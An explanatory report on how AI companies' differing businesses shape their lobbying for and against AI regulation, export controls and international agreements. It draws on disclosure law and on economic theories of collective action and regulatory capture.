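# Divided interests among AI firms and organised opposition to regulation and international agreements

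## The firms, the rules at issue and the channels of influence

Companies that build and sell artificial intelligence (AI) try to shape the laws that govern it, but they do not all want the same laws. The leading AI companies and smaller start-ups had been asking Washington for a single federal standard in place of differing state laws, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. In one week of May 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, endorsed a state safety bill in Illinois. That week Anthropic also called for stricter controls on technology exports to China, a market for chip makers such as Nvidia. Rival campaign groups, some aligned with OpenAI and others with Anthropic, were spending millions on candidates. Yet in September six AI firms signed the same voluntary safety accord with President Trump, as Mascellino reported in *Trump,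 Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

AI firms that disagree in this way may still be able to block rules and treaties. Firms that fight over one rule may agree about the next, and a rich company may not need the others' help to stop a bill. Their disagreement ought to make regulation easier, though, because it gives a government allies inside the industry.

### From chip to product

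*Unpacking the AI supply chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti, 2025) divides the industry into five layers: hardware, cloud computing, training data, foundation models (large general models that other software builds on) and applications. Two other groups that matter for politics cut across these layers: developers that publish their models for anyone to download, and investors that own stakes in companies at several layers.

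Nvidia designs the graphics processors on which most AI models run. Gambacorta and Shreeti put its share of that market above 90% and note that its bundled CUDA software makes it costly for customers to switch. Other companies manufacture the chips, and *The AI Technology Stack* (Narechania, 2025) notes that this work is concentrated at the Taiwanese firm TSMC. Nvidia's customers are mostly other firms in the AI supply chain. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter to late October 2026. A summary of the company's securities filing, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), splits the data-centre revenue into $60.1 billion from "hyperscale" customers, which operate the very largest data centres, and $47.5 billion from specialist AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses.

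Cloud providers fill data centres with these chips and rent out the computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold nearly three-quarters of the world market, according to Gambacorta and Shreeti. Their customers include ordinary businesses and AI developers, and some deals with developers involve more than cash. Microsoft supplied OpenAI with computing in exchange for the exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's GPT models through its cloud, according to SOMO's *The real winners of the AI Race*. The original agreement also barred OpenAI from using any other cloud, but the two companies later renegotiated that term.

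Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are the cloud providers' most prominent customers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models by subscription or by usage. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* estimates that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. It lists Amazon, Google together with the chip firm Broadcom, and SpaceX as Anthropic's sources of computing. SpaceX owns xAI, so Anthropic rents processors from a rival's owner.

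Open-weight developers, such as Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China, publish the trained parameters of their models, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. Because the models are free to copy, these firms have to earn money in other ways, such as hosting them or adapting them for customers. Developers share open-weight models on Hugging Face, a platform with more than 3 million models and over 18 million users. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Jensen Huang (2026), then Nvidia's chief executive, promised in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that users would not need Nvidia's chips, and argued that open models let start-ups and universities build on advanced capabilities without training every model from scratch.

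Application firms turn models into products. Palantir, for example, builds custom AI platforms for corporations and government agencies, including in defence. Such firms can pay a frontier developer for access or run an open-weight model themselves.

Venture investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia fund young companies in return for shares, and profit when those companies list on the stock market or are sold. AI firms have many other owners too. In June 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Fortune (2026) listed Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among its backers, alongside Sequoia, other venture firms and the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi. Gambacorta and Shreeti report that large technology companies provided 67% of the funding for generative AI start-ups in 2023.

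Google and Microsoft each operate at several stages of the AI supply chain. Google designs its own AI chips, rents out computing, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its consumer products. It also supplies and partly owns Anthropic, a competitor. Microsoft runs a cloud, sells its own AI applications and has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. "Cloud provider" and "frontier developer" therefore describe lines of business rather than whole companies, and a rule that helps one line may hurt another in the same company.

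### The rules in dispute

Several kinds of rule apply directly to developers. Transparency rules require a company to publish or file information about its models and how it manages their risks. The Illinois bill, SB 315, would require safety reports from AI developers, much as laws in California and New York do. Testing and audit rules go further by requiring a developer to check a model for dangerous abilities or failures, and may have outsiders examine the results or the company's procedures. Liability rules determine who pays when an AI system causes harm, and a legislature can use them to expand a company's liability or shield it from claims.

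A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, usually stated as a number of arithmetic operations, above which a legal duty applies to a model or its developer. A developer can estimate a model's training computation before training starts, but nobody can measure the model's capabilities until it exists. However, computation is only a rough proxy for capability.

In the United States, preemption means that federal law overrides state law. It determines which government makes the rules but not how strict they are, so two firms may both ask for "one federal standard" while one hopes for a demanding law and the other for a law with almost no requirements.

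Export controls limit the sale or supply of a technology, here mainly advanced AI chips, to certain countries or buyers. In November 2026 Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China in its forecast for the following quarter. Limits on open weights would restrict the publication of some models' weights or attach conditions to it, such as prior testing. Supporters of such limits point out that a developer cannot recall a model once others have copied it.

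Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities advance, without stopping development. It could involve a compulsory wait between generations of models, or a government power to delay a training run. International restraint is an agreement between states to limit or slow some kinds of AI development, or to subject them to shared checks. Not all companies reject international rules. In May 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, proposed a global system of AI governance that might include China. A proposal this general commits a company to very little, since it does not specify what states would check or what they could forbid.

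### Channels of influence and what the public can see

Registered lobbying of the federal government is the most closely documented channel in the United States. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid by a client, contacts senior officials or legislators more than once, and spends at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. A company with in-house lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. For an outside lobbying firm, the threshold is $3,500 in income from a client.

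Registered companies and lobbying firms file quarterly reports that list the lobbyists' names, the houses of Congress and agencies they contacted, the specific issues with any bill numbers, and a sum of money rounded to the nearest $10,000. Filers do not have to disclose which side the company took, so firms that lobbied for and against the same bill can file identical entries. This is a serious gap for anyone studying divisions within an industry.

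The sums are also hard to interpret. Each quarterly report gives one total, with no breakdown by issue. Any figure for "AI lobbying", such as the record $130 million for 2025 in Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026), therefore depends on how much of Microsoft's or Meta's spending an analyst counts as AI. Companies can also choose between accounting methods. Those using the lobbying law's definitions leave out media fees for advertisements that urge citizens to contact their representatives, while those using the tax code's definitions include state lobbying and grassroots campaigns.

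POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts the combined federal lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the third quarter of 2026. POGO quotes an advocate who says all the money is on the side of no regulation, but also notes that some companies favour more oversight. The filings are not enough to determine which description of the spending is more accurate.

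The lobbying reports that companies do file seem to be mostly accurate. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) estimated from a random sample of 101 quarterly reports that lobbyists had paperwork to support the income or expenses in 94% of such reports, though about 22% may not have properly disclosed lobbyists' past government posts. The law does not require GAO, Congress's auditor, to find lobbyists who never registered or to check whether the reports cover all the lobbying that took place.

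Trade associations lobby on behalf of the firms that fund them and file reports under their own names. The public can see what an association spent and on which issues, but has more trouble seeing who directed its lobbying. An association must list a member that gives more than $5,000 in a quarter towards its lobbying and also takes an active part in planning or supervising it. It need not name a passive member, such as one that only pays dues, attends general meetings or answers a questionnaire. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether a given member wanted the association's campaign, tolerated it or argued against it and lost. Companies must also include the lobbying share of their dues in their own totals, so a sum that combines companies with their associations, like the one in Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), can count the same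 dollars twice.

Election spending runs mainly through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Some nonprofits also spend on elections but need not name their donors, so critics call them "dark money" groups. If such a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the public record shows the nonprofit's name but not its donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had put over $180 million into super PACs and these nonprofits ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter campaign finance law, treats these donors as one small bloc with a common interest. The donors have more in common in their method than in their aims, because some of the money came from OpenAI's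 side and some from Anthropic's. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the groups backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz as an effort to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them.

Some executives have direct access to the head of government. On 29 September 2026, technology leaders including Huang met Trump at the White House. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that they agreed on voluntary safety standards with independent audits, and that Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres despite local objections. Mascellino reports that the terms also included internal controls and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the bargain as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

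Private conversations leave much less of a record than a meeting like that one, which produces photographs and a document. The president is a covered official under the lobbying law, so a chief executive who presses the company's case with him may well be lobbying. But a chief executive who spends less than a fifth of their time on such work is not a "lobbyist", and the company's report need not name them. A registered company adds the plane ticket and part of the executive's salary to its quarterly lobbying total. Such access can also depend heavily on one person. Huang, who was often at Trump's side in Washington, resigned on 12 November 2026, as Grantham-Philips reported in *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* (2026), so earlier examples of Nvidia's access may not describe its standing now.

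### Position, lobbying and outcome

A firm's stated position is what it publicly says it wants, whether in an endorsement, a blog post or testimony. Its lobbying is what it asks officials for and what it pays others to ask for. The policy outcome is what the government then does, whether it passes a law, drops a bill, delays a deadline or rewrites a clause. These are easy to confuse. OpenAI and Anthropic took a public position when they endorsed Illinois's SB 315, but an endorsement does not rule out private requests to soften a bill. Federal lobbying reports cannot be used to check for such requests, because they do not cover contacts with Illinois legislators and do not record which side a firm took.

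An outcome that benefits a firm is weak evidence that the firm caused it. In May 2026 the European Parliament agreed to dilute and delay the European Union's AI rules, to the advantage of American companies. Axios linked the change to Europe's own wish to attract start-ups and gain access to the most advanced models. Those motives could have produced much the same result with less lobbying or none.

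Firms' positions also depend on which laws they expect to pass. Lehane has praised what he calls "reverse federalism", in which large states pass similar laws until they amount to a national standard. On Axios' reading, the leading developers accept this because they know a real federal standard would be much harder to get. If that is right, OpenAI backed the Illinois bill partly because of what it expected from Congress, and its endorsements would be a poor guide to the law it would prefer.

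## Why firms join, avoid or fight a lobbying campaign

A company that dislikes a proposed rule may still decide not to fight it. Campaigns cost money and use up goodwill, and a successful one spares every company that disliked the rule, including those that contributed nothing. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that in a large group, people or firms with a shared interest usually won't help pay to pursue it unless something compels or rewards them individually. This is a collective action problem, in which all members would gain from a joint effort but each gains more by leaving it to others. Economists call a member who benefits without contributing a free rider.

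### The arithmetic of contributing

A firm that cares only about expected profit will pay towards a campaign against a rule if

L × Δp > c

where L is the firm's loss if the rule takes effect, Δp is the amount by which the firm's own contribution raises the chance of defeating the rule, and c is the cost of that contribution to the firm. The industry's total loss does not come into it.

Suppose that a rule would cost an industry $10 billion, and that a $100 million campaign would raise the chance of defeating it by 5 percentage points. The campaign's expected benefit to the whole industry is $500 million (5% of $10 billion), so a firm gains from funding it alone if it would bear more than 20% of the loss. A firm that would bear 30% has an expected benefit of $150 million and will pay for the whole campaign if it has to, while a firm that would bear 0.1% has an expected benefit of only $0.5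 million and leaves the cost to others.

If the industry instead consisted of a thousand firms that each bore 0.1% of the loss, each would gain $500,000 if they all paid $100,000. But if the campaign's effect is proportional to its budget, one firm's $100,000 raises the chance of success by 0.005 percentage points, which is worth $500 to that firm. Each firm does better by keeping its money, so the campaign never starts.

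A rival that would make $2 billion from the rule loses $100 million in expectation from the campaign, so it would spend up to that much to cancel the campaign's effect. Cancelling part of the effect may be enough. The firm with 30% of the loss breaks even when the effect falls from 5 points to about 3.3, so a rival that can credibly threaten to undo a little over a third of it can make the campaign a bad investment before either side spends anything. A large firm that changes sides hurts the campaign more than one that stays neutral, because it funds the opposition as well as withholding its contribution.

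No company knows Δp in advance, or even afterwards, so real decisions are much rougher than this, but the example does show why the number and size of firms matter. In a dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), Olson gave two conditions, either of which can eventually make joint action possible. One is that the group is small. Two large firms that gain equally from a tax loophole each get half the benefit of any lobbying for it, and each notices what the other does, so they have reason to bargain over the cost, whereas a member of a group of a million has nobody to bargain with.

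Free riding can remain a problem even when only a few firms are involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that a subgroup which would gain by paying for everyone faces its own collective action problem. In the example, two firms that each bear 15% of the loss would each gain $75 million from the $100 million campaign. Neither would pay for it alone, but their combined gain would be $150 million, so the campaign depends on a deal between them.

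Olson's other condition is a selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether a member has contributed. American farm organisations, for example, got most of their members by deducting dues from the rebates that associated cooperatives and insurance companies paid. Professional bodies offer their members publications, referrals and insurance. A trade association can work the same way if its members join for services and their dues also pay for lobbying.

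When a group's members differ greatly in size, Olson expected an "exploitation of the great by the small". The member with the most at stake buys as much lobbying as suits it, and the others buy none because they benefit anyway. By this reasoning, a chip maker or frontier developer would pay for most of a campaign that also benefits thousands of application firms. The largest AI companies can easily afford to do so. Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter of 2026 was more than a thousand times the $100 million in the example. The chance to free ride is therefore unlikely to stop such a company from lobbying, and its choice will depend mainly on whether the rule would hurt or help it.

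Small firms may have more influence than Olson allowed. Esteban and Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modelled competing groups whose members face rising costs of lobbying. If each member's cost rises with the square of its effort or faster, a larger group is more effective than a smaller one whatever the prize, because many small efforts then cost much less in total than a few big ones. For example, a thousand start-up founders can each easily phone their local legislator once, but a large company cannot buy a thousand sincere calls. Even when costs rise more slowly, larger groups can win if enough of the prize is "public", meaning that one member's share does not reduce another's, as is mostly true of the defeat of a rule.

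### Firms that want the rule

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler asked why industries so often seek regulation. He argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Taxes on whiskey and playing cards were among the exceptions. An industry can ask the state for subsidies, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products or help in fixing prices. Limits on entry are often worth more than a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that share it. Consumers lose, but each loses too little to organise. According to ProMarket (2021), an economics publication, Stigler took from Olson the idea that a compact group of producers will organise more successfully than consumers.

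Stigler's best evidence concerns two kinds of business that wanted opposite rules. In the early 1930s American railways were losing freight to lorries, and every state limited the weight of lorries. Stigler compared the limits across 48 states and found that they were looser where farmers owned many lorries, where rail journeys were long (lorries competed with trains mainly over short distances) and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel lorries. The railways' influence was clear in Texas and Louisiana, where a lorry that served two or more railway stations could carry 7,000 pounds, while one that served a single station, and so did not compete with the trains, could carry 14,000. Stigler acknowledged that his other test, on the licensing of occupations, gave much weaker results.

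Stigler expected that in a divided industry, opponents who are few, rich and easy to organise would weaken, delay or prevent a rule, just as the same traits would help its supporters. He also expected small firms to get more from politics than their market share would suggest. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8%. A law that exempts smaller AI developers would fit this pattern, although legislators may have other reasons for an exemption, such as the lower capability of most small models.

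People now associate Stigler's article with regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated firms, or some of them, instead of the public, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase appears nowhere in it. Critics of Anthropic accuse it of capture when it supports safety laws. But a rule can favour large firms and still do some good. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, treats the American requirement that drug makers prove their products safe and effective. Large companies can bear the cost of proof far more easily than small innovators, but the requirement may on balance still benefit patients. So a rule that benefits a firm deserves close scrutiny, but the public may benefit from it too.

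*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a company can profit from a rule that costs it money. In lobbying, this strategy means supporting a rule because it burdens competitors more than oneself. The paper models a dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors, with the dominant firm serving the demand that the small firms don't meet. If a compulsory standard raises the small firms' production costs, they supply less at any given price, and the dominant firm can charge more. It gains if, at its original output, the price rises by more than its own average cost.

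Suppose the standard adds $10 to the small firms' cost of producing each extra unit and $2 to the dominant firm's average cost. The model implies a price rise, at that output, of

$10 × s / (s + d)

where s is the number of extra units the small firms would supply if the price rose by $1, and d is the number of units by which customers would cut their purchases. If s and d are equal, the price rises by $5 and the dominant firm earns $3 more on each unit. If d is nine times s, the price rises by only $1 and the dominant firm loses. A company that sells something customers can easily do without therefore has less to gain from burdening its competitors.

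AI rules fit this model imperfectly. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, observe that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which grow with output. An audit or a safety report is mostly a fixed cost, because it costs roughly the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a million. A fixed cost does not make a small firm charge more for the next unit, but it may drive the firm out of business or discourage it from starting. Salop and Scheffman counted this as another way for the dominant firm to gain. They also found that a rule that burdens all firms equally can raise profits across an industry that newcomers cannot easily enter, provided customers have few alternatives. Such a rule might meet little opposition from the firms it covers, even if it is costly. Customers usually lose when costs and prices rise, though a standard that makes the product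 more valuable to them may offset the higher price.

The economist Bruce Yandle came to a similar view from inside the US government. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability to review proposed regulations, and expected to find industry fighting the expensive ones. Instead, some industry representatives feared that the reviewers would get rid of those regulations. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle 1983) compares this with laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds, which gives the laws a public justification. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they shut competitors for a day. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (Yandle 1999) adds that the bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on winning political support for the laws.

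The theory's most useful claim is that a group's support for a law depends on the law's details. Bootleggers want a ban on Sunday sales but would not support a ban on Sunday drinking. Similarly, the American Clean Air Act of 1977 required all new coal-fired plants, even those burning clean coal, to install costly scrubbers, which clean a power station's exhaust. Yandle reports that groups tied to high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States celebrated along with most environmentalists. Miners of low-sulphur coal in the West lost the advantage of their cleaner product. A limit on emissions would have let power companies meet the target by buying western coal, so eastern and western coal producers had opposite interests in how Congress pursued the same environmental goal.

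Yandle predicts that when an industry is split, a rule has the best chance of passing and lasting if some firms (the "bootleggers") and a moral cause (the "Baptists") both want it, and that its wording will suit those firms. The theory's weakness is that its evidence consists of cases chosen because they fit. Yandle wrote that once one knows the theory, bootleggers and Baptists "are everywhere", but one would also see them everywhere if the theory were too vague to be disproved. It is especially hard to apply to a company that profits from a safety rule and also believes in it. The political scientists Robert Falkner and Amanda Kennard have studied similar splits over environmental agreements.

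### How often business wins

These theories suggest that a united industry should be formidable. In *American Business and Political Power* (2000), Mark Smith tested that idea on American lawmaking since the Second World War. Smith used the positions of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce to identify what business as a whole wanted. The Chamber's members include large and small companies from many industries, and they disagree about so much that it can take a strong position only where most of them want the same thing.

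Smith found that when companies unite, they lose legislative battles unless the public is on their side. The issues that unite them, such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability, also get the most media attention. Voters learn about these issues, candidates take different sides, and legislators become more responsive to their constituents. Companies had the most influence when they first worked with think tanks and other organisations to change public opinion.

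In Smith's account, the kind of issue determines both whether business unites and how much attention the public pays, so the finding does not show that unity weakens business. Companies that chose to disagree about air pollution would not make the public lose interest in it. The Chamber's official position may also hide some dissent among its members. Smith studied agreement across American business as a whole, whereas AI firms could all agree on a technical rule that other industries and most voters ignore. The finding should therefore apply best to AI disputes that the public follows closely.

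In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) studied routine lobbying as well as the famous fights. They sampled organisations from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to Medicaid payments for clinical social workers. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for four years. They grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a "side", whether or not the members worked together, and counted 214 sides.

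Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 after four. When it did change, the change was usually large. After four years, the researchers counted 27 significant changes and 13 modest ones.

Money was a poor predictor of which side won a lobbying fight. Baumgartner and colleagues found that the side that spent more on lobbying got its way 52% of the time, and the side with more campaign contributions did so 47% of the time. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

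One reason is that rich organisations often had allies with little money. Telephone companies that wanted to abolish a tax on calls recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups, and all of them lost. Another is that a strong campaign by one side drew opposition from the other. Where both sides were organised, well-funded campaigns for change tended to face well-funded defenders, like the rival in the worked example that spends to cancel a campaign. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance of resources. The defenders of existing policy kept it in six of the seven cases where they were much richer. Policy changed in five of the twelve cases where the challengers were much richer, about the same rate as for all 98 issues. These are very few cases, but in them a large advantage in resources seems to have been more useful for stopping change than for achieving it.

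The researchers used a statistical model of the same data to separate the effect of resources from that of the president's administration. The table gives their estimates of each side's chance of success after two years. "Low" and "high" refer to the 20th and 80th percentiles of a side's resources relative to its opponents'.

| Side | Comparison | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Defending existing policy | Low to high relative resources | 76% to 94% |
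| Defending existing policy | Administration not pushing for change, then pushing for it | 88% to 29% |
| Seeking change | Low to high relative resources | 17% to 32% |
| Seeking change | Administration not defending existing policy, then defending it | 24% to 6% |

Resources helped both sides over two years, but the effect was weaker or absent after four. The administration's position mattered much more, at least for the defenders. An AI company that wins the president's support may therefore gain more than one that outspends its opponents.

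Lobbying money is more effective than these results suggest, because organisations spend most where they expect a hard fight. Baumgartner and colleagues also stress that existing policy reflects earlier lobbying, and that many issues never reach the agenda. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) adds that even when the two sides' total resources cancel out, the positions of a few entrenched groups can still influence which policies pass. A company the size of Nvidia might be one of these groups.

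### Divided opponents and the advantage of blocking

By Olson's reasoning, a split among firms should weaken opposition to a rule, because fewer firms contribute and some may fund the other side. Yet Smith found that companies often lost even when they were united, and in the 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues studied, defenders of existing policy usually won whether or not they had more money. Neither study directly measures the effect of a split. Smith looked at issues on which business agreed. Baumgartner and colleagues recorded disagreement among allies, but counted it together with other obstacles, such as cost concerns and partisanship, and the total had no clear effect on who won.

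Data from Baumgartner and colleagues suggest why a divided industry can still block a law. Defenders of the status quo only have to agree to oppose a change. They were on one side on almost every issue in the study, while on 22 issues the advocates of change were split into camps that worked against one another. An open-weight developer that fears limits on publication and a frontier developer that objects to outside audits may have nothing else in common, but both can oppose the same bill. Even a company that sincerely wants regulation can help defeat a bill by holding out for a different text.

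Blocking a bill also takes less work than passing one. In a conference paper from the same project, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2006) found that supporters of the status quo engaged in far fewer lobbying activities than its challengers. This keeps down the cost in Olson's condition, so a single firm with enough at stake may be able to stop a bill even after most of its competitors have dropped out. A split helps regulation most when the firms that leave the opposition then support a particular bill and bring government allies with them. If they only stay silent, the remaining opponents may still have enough money to block it.

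The side defending existing law has the advantage, and it may not be the side that wants less regulation. Once a state has passed an AI safety law, companies that want Congress to override it are the ones seeking change. They have to unite behind a federal bill, while a competitor that can accept the state law only has to oppose that bill.

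## How a firm's business shapes what it wants from regulation

A company's likely position on a rule depends on what it sells, whether the rule's costs grow with its sales, and who its rivals are. Comments on the US AI Action Plan are a good test of such predictions because competing companies answered the same request within a few weeks. The White House invited comments on 6 February 2025 and accepted them until 15 March. But the administration had already declared American "dominance" in AI to be its goal, so the companies probably sounded keener on growth than they would have elsewhere.

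### Chips and computing

A chip maker earns more when more organisations, in more countries, train and run AI models. Testing duties and liability fall on its customers, so it should care about them only if they reduce orders. Export controls directly close markets to it. Limits on open-weight models would also reduce its sales, because everyone who runs these models needs processors, and limits on the pace of AI development could delay purchases of chips for training.

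Nvidia's conduct fits this prediction. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers and capped how many advanced chips most of them could buy. Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle lobbied against it. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia was at the time selling more chips abroad than in the United States and earning 17% of its revenue in China. Its head of government affairs complained in *NVIDIA Statement on the Biden Administration's Misguided 'AI Diffusion' Rule* (Finkle) that the rule would weaken America's competitiveness.

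A cloud provider rents out computing and has little reason to care who trains the best model. It cares about where it may install chips and whether it is liable for what its customers do. Google raised both concerns in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). It said that the Diffusion rule put disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers. It also proposed that whoever has most control over a step in building or using AI should be liable for that step, and that developers should not be liable for misuse by customers. Google also develops models, so this principle would protect both its cloud business and its model business.

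Microsoft lobbied against the rule but said in January 2025 that it was "confident" about complying. SunStar's *Google urges for less stringent AI copyright rules* contrasts this with Google. Microsoft may have expected the rule to burden its competitors more, or it may simply have lost the argument and wanted to reassure customers.

Export controls can help cloud providers when chips are scarce, because American buyers then compete with fewer foreign ones. Webull's *Nvidia CEO Huang Blasts Proposed State AI Laws Moments After Trump Meeting* reports that major cloud providers backed the GAIN AI Act, a bill to tighten export controls.

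Cloud providers gain business from open-weight models, since many users rent machines to run them. But Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic, which competes with those models. A Harvard Kennedy School paper on the comments, *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), lists Amazon among the companies that saw openness as a security risk. The evidence is weak, because the Amazon passage the paper quotes on this point is about cyber defence and does not mention open models.

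### Closed and open models

A closed frontier developer keeps its model's weights private and sells access. The costs of testing and reporting are mostly fixed, so they burden larger firms less. If they came to $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. Liability claims, however, tend to grow with the number of users. A large closed developer is therefore likely to accept testing duties more readily than liability. It is also likely to welcome export controls that slow its Chinese rivals, and limits on open-weight models, which are free substitutes for its product.

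Anthropic's requests mostly fit its business. Anthropic (2025) told the White House that if there is evidence that AI systems pose critical national security risks, the government should require developers to test for them. It also asked for export controls on certain model weights and on the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold to China. Under the Diffusion rule, buyers in middle-tier countries could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic wanted a lower limit to prevent smuggling.

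OpenAI has a similar business but asked for something quite different. OpenAI (2025) proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership in which companies would share information about risks with the federal government. In return, the companies would get liability protections, including preemption of state laws on frontier-model security such as California's SB 1047, a safety bill the governor vetoed in 2024. OpenAI wanted to keep the Diffusion rule's three tiers but put more countries in the top tier and abolish country caps on computing. It called the choice between open and closed models a false one and wanted open models to be readily available in friendly countries.

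OpenAI and Anthropic have different customers, which may explain part of this. OpenAI had more than 400 million ChatGPT users and described the world outside China and its few allies as its "total addressable market", so limits on computing abroad threatened its growth. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which may pay more to buy from a firm with a reputation for safety. However, anyone who already knows the two firms' positions can always find some commercial difference that seems to explain them.

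An AI developer that slowed down alone would lose customers. If its rivals slowed down too, each could spend less on training and keep its place in the market. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own.

An open-weight developer can test a model before release, but it cannot monitor or switch off the copies that other people run. It therefore cannot comply with a duty to stop later misuse, and liability for that misuse could be ruinous. Export controls on weights would effectively ban publication, because anyone in any country can download a published file.

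Meta (2024) told the US Commerce Department that openness leads to "better, safer products, faster innovation, and a larger market". According to The Decoder, Meta argued that developers should decide for themselves how openly to release a model. In its 2025 comment, Meta opposed export controls on weights. The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open-source AI, also opposed them. But an American open-weight developer may gain from chip controls if its Chinese rivals get fewer processors.

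### Applications and investors

A firm that builds applications on other companies' models wants those models to be cheap and to have several suppliers to choose from. It should also want developers to pay when their models cause harm, and to test the models so that it knows more about what it is buying. Google took the opposite view on liability, arguing that the firms that deploy a model are often best placed to understand the risks of a particular use. Developers and application firms would both like less liability in total, but each gains by shifting what remains to the other.

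The evidence on application firms is mixed. Cloudflare, which sells internet security and network services, asked the government to let open-source models be transferred freely around the world, which would keep models cheap. But ServiceNow, which sells workplace software, wanted standards for testing and documentation to be voluntary. It may have feared that compulsory standards would cover its own products as well as its suppliers'.

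A compliance cost that is trivial for Google can ruin a start-up and wipe out its venture investors' stakes. In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), the investor Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) said that some start-ups have no lawyer on staff and argued that the law should punish harmful uses of AI instead of regulating how developers build models. a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* adds that rules on development make it harder for small companies to compete with larger platforms. This is the theory of raising rivals' costs from the rival's point of view. Another investor, True Ventures, opposed making developers pay for harms caused by later users and proposed a law to limit AI companies' liability.

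In *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), Andreessen Horowitz described itself as a leading investor in open-source AI developers. Limits on open weights would hurt such an investor because those developers would lose their product and other start-ups in its portfolio would lose a free input.

### Who gains and loses

The table shows what these incentives predict. "Split" means that the incentives conflict or that similar companies disagreed, and each cell marked this way gives an example.

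| Firm type | Testing duties | Liability | Export controls on chips | Open-weight limits | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Indifferent | Indifferent | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| Cloud providers | Indifferent | Loss if they must answer for customers | Split: Google objected to the burden, but major providers backed the GAIN AI Act | Split: more hosting business, but Amazon may see a security risk | Loss |
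| Closed frontier developers | Split: Anthropic accepted required tests, OpenAI wanted voluntary ones | Loss | Split: Anthropic wanted tighter limits, OpenAI no country caps | Split: Anthropic wanted export limits on some weights, OpenAI wanted open models available | Split: Anthropic will not slow down alone |
| Open-weight developers | Loss, mainly for small firms | Loss | Gain for American firms, loss for Chinese ones | Loss | Gain if only the leaders must slow |
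| Application firms | Split: better information, but ServiceNow wanted voluntary standards | Split: a gain if developers pay, but Google would often place the duty on deployers | Indifferent | Loss | Small loss |
| Venture investors | Loss | Loss | Indifferent, unless they own chip firms | Loss | Loss |

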